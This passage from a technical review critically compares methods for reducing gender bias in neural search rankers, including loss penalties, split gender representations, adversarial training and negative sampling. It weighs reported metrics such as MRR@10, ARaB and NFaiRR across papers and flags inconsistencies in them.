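The article justifies penalising relevant passages by saying that there are "often multiple relevant documents for a single query", so the ranker can prefer the less biased ones. This contradicts the 2022 paper's figure of 1.06 relevant passages per query, and most MS MARCO queries offer no such choice. The penalty seems more likely to work by making the ranker train less on gendered relevant passages. The ranker would then have less opportunity to learn that gendered words signal relevance, but would still learn to match passages to queries from the neutral relevant passages.

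### How large the gains are

These percentages depend heavily on the starting point. On the 215 queries, the article's ordinary BERT-Mini ranker has an MRR@10 of 0.18, a term-frequency ARaB of 0.17 and an NFaiRR of 0.81. Penalising relevant passages brings these to about 0.20, 0.07 and 0.88. The ranker then roughly matches the ordinary BERT-Mini of the 2022 sampling paper on relevance and NFaiRR, but its ARaB is still more than twice as high.

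The ELECTRA result on the 1,765 queries is better evidence. The ordinary ranker has an MRR@10 of 0.30 and an ARaB of 0.07 on these queries, almost the same as in the 2022 loss-function paper. The penalty on relevant passages lowers ARaB to about 0.02 without reducing relevance.

The gains in relevance are less certain. The article marks BERT-Mini's 1.1% rise on the 1,765 queries as statistically significant, but the caption of a later chart describes the same rise as not significant. The article does not mark the 7.7% fall from penalising negative examples as significant, nor does it report how much results varied between the five runs.

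Seyedsalehi and colleagues also tried a pointwise loss, which compares each passage's score with a label of 1 or 0 instead of comparing two passages. With BERT-Mini and a penalty on relevant passages, ARaB fell by only 14% on the 215 queries and 12% on the 1,765. The group concludes that the pairwise loss is the better basis for a fair ranker.

However, the ordinary pointwise ranker had less bias to remove. On the 215 queries, its ARaB was 0.05 without a penalty, compared with 0.07 for the pairwise ranker after the penalty. The evidence for the pairwise loss is stronger with ELECTRA on the 1,765 queries, where the ordinary pointwise ranker had an ARaB of 0.13. The measures also gave sharply conflicting results in one pointwise test. When the group used ELECTRA on the 215 queries and rewarded both kinds of passage, ARaB fell by 49%, but the LIWC gap rose by 22% and NFaiRR fell by 4%.

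The article reports larger bias reductions than those of AdvBert, another group's method. CODER, a ranker from a different group that also adds a neutrality term to its loss, reduced bias about as much as the penalty on relevant passages but lost considerably more MRR.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The group tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 for the penalty on relevant passages. As the weight rose, the bias measures and NFaiRR improved, but MRR fell steadily. The article doesn't state which weight produced the main results, so it is hard to know how much tuning it takes to get both less bias and better relevance.

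The formula shows why large weights hurt. With a base margin of 1, a weight of 5 and a relevant passage with a bias score of 1, the margin is −4. Two squeezed scores can differ by at most 2, so the loss is zero whatever the ranker does, and the ranker learns nothing from that passage. This has the same effect as deleting the passage from the training data, which would explain a drop in relevance like the one Seyedsalehi found when training on neutral examples alone.

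### A bias score with a sign

Bagheri and his coauthors acknowledge that they studied only gender, only as male or female, and only in English. They have not adapted the method to listwise losses, which score all of a query's passages together, because penalties on different passages could cancel out. They also acknowledge that their Boolean bias score cannot measure how biased a passage is.

The definition of that score has a problem they don't discuss. It is the female magnitude minus the male magnitude, so a passage with only female words gets 1, one with only male words gets −1, and one with both or neither gets 0. Taken literally, with the base margin and weight both at 1, the ranker would have to score a negative example with only female words at least 2 below the relevant passage, but one with only male words merely no higher than it. Among relevant passages, the larger margin would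 go to those with only male words. Both effects would favour passages about men.

The results don't look like that. If the article uses ARaB's usual sign, the ordinary rankers leaned male, and every pairwise variant reduced that lean. NFaiRR, which ignores the direction of bias, also rose every time. The neutrality score treats the two genders alike, so the close match between penalising both and rewarding both with BERT-Mini also suggests that the penalty did the same.

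The group probably trained with the absolute value of the difference. Elsewhere, the article describes the score as a binary label for whether a passage is biased, and the lemma in Seyedsalehi's thesis assumes that the score is never negative. But the thesis attributes the same results to the term-frequency score instead of the Boolean one, so at least one of the two descriptions is wrong. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which score was used, because the Boolean score would not penalise a passage that mentions both genders, while the term-frequency score would penalise it heavily if it mentioned one gender much more often than the other.

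## Separating gender from content inside the model, and how the methods compare

A neural ranker turns each query and passage into a vector before scoring them. The sampling strategy and the loss penalties influence that vector only indirectly. In *Gender disentangled representation learning in neural rankers*, Seyedsalehi, Salamat and colleagues (2025) tried to control its contents by splitting it into a ranking part and a gender part. The ranker scores passages using only the ranking part.

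### How the split works

An encoder such as MiniLM processes the query and passage together and outputs a vector. One small network computes the relevance score from the ranking part, and another predicts from the gender part whether the text is male or female. Both networks train together with the encoder on a combined loss:

```
loss         = α · ranking loss + β · gender loss
gender loss  = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]
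```

The ranking loss is the ordinary margin loss, computed from the ranking part's scores alone. In the gender loss, y is the gender label (1 or 0) and p is the predicted probability that the label is 1. The weights α and β balance the two tasks. If the label is 1, a prediction of 0.9 gives a gender loss of about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.5 gives 0.69. The article doesn't explain how the group labelled passages that mention neither gender, although most passages mention neither.

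The split costs little. Training with MiniLM took about three minutes longer than the ordinary 96, and scoring slowed by about a microsecond.

The weakness is that the loss rewards gender information in the gender part but does not penalise it in the ranking part. Suppose right answers in the training data contain "he" slightly more often than wrong ones. An encoder that stores this signal in both parts has the same gender loss as one that stores it only in the gender part, but it can also use the signal to rank, so its ranking loss is lower. The combined loss therefore favours the encoder that leaks gender into the ranking part. If gender information does leave the ranking part, this is a side effect of training on two tasks at once.

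The article predicts that the ranker will be "unable to access, even implicitly, any gender data", but its own appendix acknowledges that nothing forces gender out of the ranking part and presents this as useful flexibility.

### How much gender remains in the ranking part

The group checked the separation with an association test. It uses 80 sentences such as "This is a mother", 80 such as "This is a father", and more than 55 each about the arts and about science. The test measures whether the vectors of the female sentences lie closer to the arts than those of the male sentences do:

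```
s(w)        = average cosine(w, arts) − average cosine(w, science)
effect size = (average s of female − average s of male) / standard deviation of s
```

With MiniLM, the effect size fell from 0.482 for the ordinary vector to 0.368 for the ranking part. With BERT-Mini, it fell from 0.256 to 0.214. The ranking part therefore still has about 76% of the original association in MiniLM and 84% in BERT-Mini.

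In another test, the group took pairs such as "he" and "she", subtracted one vector from the other, and measured how much of the variation among these differences lay along a single direction. A large share usually indicates that the vectors encode gender. The share was higher in the ranking part than in the ordinary ranker, which the group interpreted as a sign that the ranking part was separated from gender. But they interpreted an even higher share in the gender part as a sign that it captures gender, and the same kind of result can't support both conclusions. The share also rose for random words, so the increase may have little to do with gender.

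A third test swapped "he" and "she" in sentences about 20 occupations. The swap changed the ranking part less than the gender part. This supports the claim that the gender part captures gender information, but it doesn't show that pronouns have no effect on the ranking part.

A more direct check would be to train a new classifier to predict gender from the ranking part and report its accuracy. The group built such a classifier as an adversary, but reported only its effect on the rankings.

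### Results with two encoders, and with an adversary

The adversary works much as it does in AdvBert, except that its input is only the ranking part. The table compares ordinary training, the split alone, and the split with the adversary, all on the top ten results:

| Encoder, queries | Training | MRR@10 | Term-frequency ARaB | NFaiRR | LIWC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, 215 | Ordinary | 0.1602 | 0.1374 | 0.8107 | 1.023 |
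| | Split | 0.1877 | 0.0460 | 0.8664 | 0.840 |
| | Split + adversary | 0.1657 | 0.1237 | 0.8881 | 0.762 |
| MiniLM, 1,765 | Ordinary | 0.2673 | 0.0721 | 0.7066 | 1.560 |
| | Split | 0.2969 | 0.0131 | 0.7623 | 1.452 |
| | Split + adversary | 0.2724 | 0.0824 | 0.7915 | 1.307 |
| BERT-Mini, 215 | Ordinary | 0.1662 | 0.1058 | 0.8273 | 0.847 |
| | Split | 0.1399 | 0.0132 | 0.8583 | 0.697 |
| | Split + adversary | 0.1472 | 0.2082 | 0.8313 | 1.227 |
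| BERT-Mini, 1,765 | Ordinary | 0.2475 | 0.0560 | 0.7304 | 1.494 |
| | Split | 0.1922 | 0.0354 | 0.7565 | 1.347 |
| | Split + adversary | 0.1472 | 0.1419 | 0.7329 | 1.694 |

The split reduced bias on every measure with both encoders, but its effect on relevance depended on the encoder. On the 1,765 queries, MRR@10 rose 11% with MiniLM and fell 22% with BERT-Mini. Both changes are probably too large to be chance. The changes on the 215 queries could be chance, because noise in each query affects the average more when there are fewer queries.

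The method improves relevance only for MiniLM, although the article makes that claim for the method in general. When discussing BERT-Mini on the 1,765 queries, the article mentions the drop in bias and AdvBert's poor relevance, but not the method's own 22% loss in relevance.

It is also unclear why relevance rose with MiniLM. Training on a second task can help a model for reasons unrelated to gender. A run with the same split but random gender labels would have tested whether that happened here.

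The group concludes that the adversary improves neither relevance nor bias. This is nearly right for BERT-Mini. Adding the adversary to the split worsened all three bias measures, and ARaB rose to about twice the ordinary ranker's level on the 215 queries and about 2.5 times that level on the 1,765. However, the article gives the same MRR for both query sets, 0.1472 for the top ten and 0.1544 for the top 20, so one pair is probably a copying error.

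With MiniLM, the adversary improved NFaiRR and the LIWC gap on both query sets, but it made ARaB worse and removed most of the gain in relevance. The article misses these improvements partly because it describes an NFaiRR of 0.8881 as lower than 0.8664.

The group argues that some neutral queries have gendered answers, so a ranker needs some gender information. That could explain a loss of relevance, but not why ARaB rose so sharply with BERT-Mini. The adversary may have failed to remove the gender information. Training with the adversary also took about six times as long.

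The group's examples show what the split can do when it works. For "what body fat percentage is healthy", two of the ordinary ranker's top three passages were about girls only. After the split, all of the top three gave figures for both men and women. Avoiding gendered words would produce a worse result, because the right answer depends on sex. For a query about disability back pay, the split moved a neutral passage to first place, but the previous top passage, written as if the veteran were a man, dropped only to second.

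The split also narrowed the gap between queries about men and queries about women. MRR@10 rose from 0.3939 to 0.4093 on the male queries and from 0.3178 to 0.3511 on the female ones, so the gap shrank from 19.3% to 14.2% of the male score. Both groups gained, which is better than narrowing the gap by making male queries worse. But the gap shrank by only 0.018 in MRR@10, which could be chance with 1,405 queries of each kind. The article doesn't name the encoder used for this test, which is an important omission because the two encoders behaved so differently.

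### The sampling strategy does better on bias

The same article retested the 2022 sampling strategy, which uses heavily gendered passages as negative examples. The retest used MiniLM, and the group also tried the strategy together with the split:

| Training | MRR@10, 215 | ARaB, 215 | NFaiRR, 215 | MRR@10, 1,765 | ARaB, 1,765 | NFaiRR, 1,765 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 bias penalty | 0.1670 | 0.0867 | 0.8453 | 0.2814 | 0.0256 | 0.7396 |
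| Split | 0.1877 | 0.0460 | 0.8664 | 0.2969 | 0.0131 | 0.7623 |
| Sampling | 0.1604 | 0.0147 | 0.9596 | 0.2737 | 0.0136 | 0.8810 |
| Sampling + split | 0.1466 | 0.0103 | 0.9830 | 0.2393 | 0.0032 | 0.9150 |

On the 215 queries, the sampling strategy kept MRR@10 at the level of ordinary training and did much better than the split on both bias measures. On the 1,765 queries, the two methods had about the same ARaB, but sampling again had a much better NFaiRR. The split had the higher MRR@10 on both sets.

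This is hard to reconcile with the article's conclusion that its method reduces bias more than the best existing ones. The retest tables leave out the split on its own, so a reader has to combine two sets of tables to see that the older, simpler method removed more bias.

Combining the methods reduced bias a little further, but MRR@10 was 19% to 22% lower than with the split alone. Seyedsalehi and colleagues suggest that a ranker with the split learns relevance less well from heavily gendered negative examples than from random ones. Sampling alone looks like the better choice for most purposes, since it achieves most of the bias reduction without the drop in MRR@10.

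### Why percentages do not carry over between papers

In their later article on the loss function, Seyedsalehi and colleagues report the opposite ranking for their own method. With BERT-Mini, they write, penalising gendered relevant passages reduced bias more than the sampling strategy did on every bias measure. Their chart compares the methods by percentage change, which depends on the untreated ranker's starting score.

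Four papers from the group give that starting point for BERT-Mini on the 215 queries:

| Paper | MRR@10, untreated | Term-frequency ARaB, untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Bigdeli and colleagues, sampling strategy | 0.205 | 0.030 |
| Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2022 bias penalty | 0.203 | 0.006 |
| Seyedsalehi and colleagues, split vector | 0.166 | 0.106 |
| Seyedsalehi and colleagues, later loss function | 0.18 | 0.17 |

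The highest ARaB is about 28 times the lowest. If a new method brought ARaB to 0.03, that would be an 82% reduction from the value in the later loss-function article, a 72% reduction from that in the split-vector article, no change from that in the sampling paper and a fivefold increase from that in the 2022 penalty paper.

Different training set-ups probably explain part of this. The split-vector rankers trained for five epochs on 200,000 examples, while the later loss-function rankers trained for one epoch on 3,000,000. But the two 2022 rankers differ fivefold in starting bias, as measured by ARaB, even though they are almost equally good at relevance.

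A more useful comparison trains all the methods in the same way and reports the scores themselves. *Self-Paced Fair Ranking with Loss as a Proxy for Bias* comes closest. The anonymous version of the paper gives these scores:

| Method | MRR@10, 215 | ARaB, 215 | NFaiRR, 215 | MRR@10, 1,765 | ARaB, 1,765 | NFaiRR, 1,765 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 bias penalty | 0.1820 | 0.1492 | 0.8209 | 0.2591 | 0.0949 | 0.7289 |
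| Sampling | 0.1823 | 0.0938 | 0.9087 | 0.2558 | 0.0764 | 0.8204 |
| AdvBert | 0.1753 | 0.1054 | 0.8747 | 0.2019 | 0.2260 | 0.7132 |
| Split | 0.1859 | 0.3067 | 0.8124 | 0.2571 | 0.4150 | 0.7317 |
| Self-paced | 0.2082 | 0.0079 | 0.8797 | 0.2881 | 0.0715 | 0.7792 |

The split vector now has the highest ARaB of any method on both query sets. Its score of 0.3067 on the 215 queries is 23 times the 0.0132 that the original article reported with BERT-Mini. The paper doesn't comment on the difference. The weakness in the loss could explain it, since nothing keeps a longer training run from putting gender back into the ranking part, but so could a fault in the rerun. Either way, the original bias reduction is not yet reliable.

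The self-paced method has the best relevance and the lowest ARaB in the table. The sampling strategy has the better NFaiRR and the smaller LIWC gap on both query sets, although the paper claims that the self-paced method consistently reduces bias more. The LIWC gap is 0.56 for sampling and 0.67 for the self-paced method on the 215 queries, and 1.15 and 1.33 on the 1,765.

These scores also cast doubt on the claim that penalising relevant passages beats sampling on every bias measure. The later loss-function article used the same number of training examples, and its penalty reduced the LIWC gap on the 215 queries from 0.99 to about 0.71, compared with 0.56 for sampling. The penalty does have the lower ARaB, at about 0.07 against 0.09, so the overall result is probably mixed.

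It is unclear which model the self-paced paper used. The paper describes a two-layer BERT, but its top-ten scores for CODER on the 215 queries match those the split-vector article gives for BERT-Mini, which has four layers. At least that row may therefore come from a different model than the one it describes.

### The very low scores of AdvBert and CODER

The rival methods' scores vary even more between papers than the baselines' scores do. On the 215 queries, AdvBert's released BERT-Mini model had an MRR@10 of 0.15 in the 2022 sampling paper. AdvBert with the same encoder scored 0.04 in the split-vector article and 0.18 in the self-paced paper. On the 1,765 queries, it scored 0.008 in the split-vector article and 0.20 in the self-paced paper.

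CODER did worse still in the split-vector article. With BERT-Mini, its MRR@10 was 0.0014 on the 215 queries and about 0.00007 on the 1,765, while shuffling 1,000 candidates at random would give about 0.003. A ranker this poor will often look fair, because most passages contain no gendered words, so a random selection scores well on NFaiRR. CODER's low bias is therefore weak evidence of what the method could do in a ranker that works.

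Seyedsalehi and colleagues state in a footnote that these were the best results they could get from the published code, and that the methods' developers confirmed the very low scores over several meetings. This makes a careless mistake less likely, but AdvBert later scored 0.20, so the method itself doesn't force relevance down to 0.008. The article also reports identical MRR, ARaB and NFaiRR for AdvBert with two different encoders on the 1,765 queries, but different LIWC gaps, so at least one row is probably wrong.

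*Mitigating Bias in Search Results Through Contextual Document Reranking and Neutrality Regularization* (Zerveas, Rekabsaz and colleagues, 2022) reports a very different result for CODER, a ranker that scores many candidates together and adds a penalty when highly scored passages are far from neutral. The researchers found that CODER could reduce bias much more than adversarial training, had significantly better relevance for the same reduction in bias, and made the strength of the effect easier to control. Rekabsaz also co-created AdvBert, so the comparison was not an attempt to discredit a rival's method.

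The group's later papers add to the doubts about CODER's scores. On the 215 queries, the self-paced paper reports an MRR of 0.0014 for the top ten and 0.0001 for the top 20, which is impossible because MRR cannot fall as more of the list is counted. On the 1,765 queries, the paper's row for CODER combines bias scores that the split-vector article reports for two different encoders. The later loss-function article describes CODER as a method built on convolutional filters and expands its name as "Convolutional Debiasing for Retrieval", but the name stands for Contextual Document Embedding Reranking. Until someone reproduces CODER at a normal level of relevance, claims to have beaten it deserve little weight.

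### Work by other groups

Every comparison among Bagheri's methods comes from a paper he co-authored. No outside group appears to have published such a comparison.

The ranker that Afzali and colleagues published in November 2025 takes a related approach but adjusts bias at search time. It uses a Backpack language model, which stores several fixed vectors, called senses, for each word and represents a text as a weighted sum of them. The researchers compared the senses of pairs such as "he" and "she" and picked the two senses in which the pairs differed most. Multiplying the weights of those two senses by a number below 1 reduces their influence on the relevance score without retraining.

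With a multiplier of 0.5, term-frequency ARaB on the 1,765 queries fell modestly, from 0.064 to 0.056, slightly below BM25's 0.063. MRR@10 on the general development set fell from 0.334 to 0.325. The practical advantage is that a search engine could change the multiplier at any time, or leave it at 1 for queries about one gender. As with the split vector, gender information could remain in the parts of the representation that the method does not change.

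Afzali and colleagues tested none of Bagheri's methods. They compared their model with BM25 and four older neural rankers on bias, but with a GPT-2 ranker of similar size only on relevance. Their model has 170 million parameters, far fewer than the large language models now in use, so the results may not carry over to rankers built on those.

*Towards Fair Rankings* (2025) instead proposes using large language models to detect and measure gender bias in ranked results. Such a model could in principle recognise a stereotype that contains no gendered words, which ARaB and NFaiRR miss because they rely on word lists. Rescoring the existing methods' results in this way would help show whether those methods reduce stereotypes or only the words on the lists.
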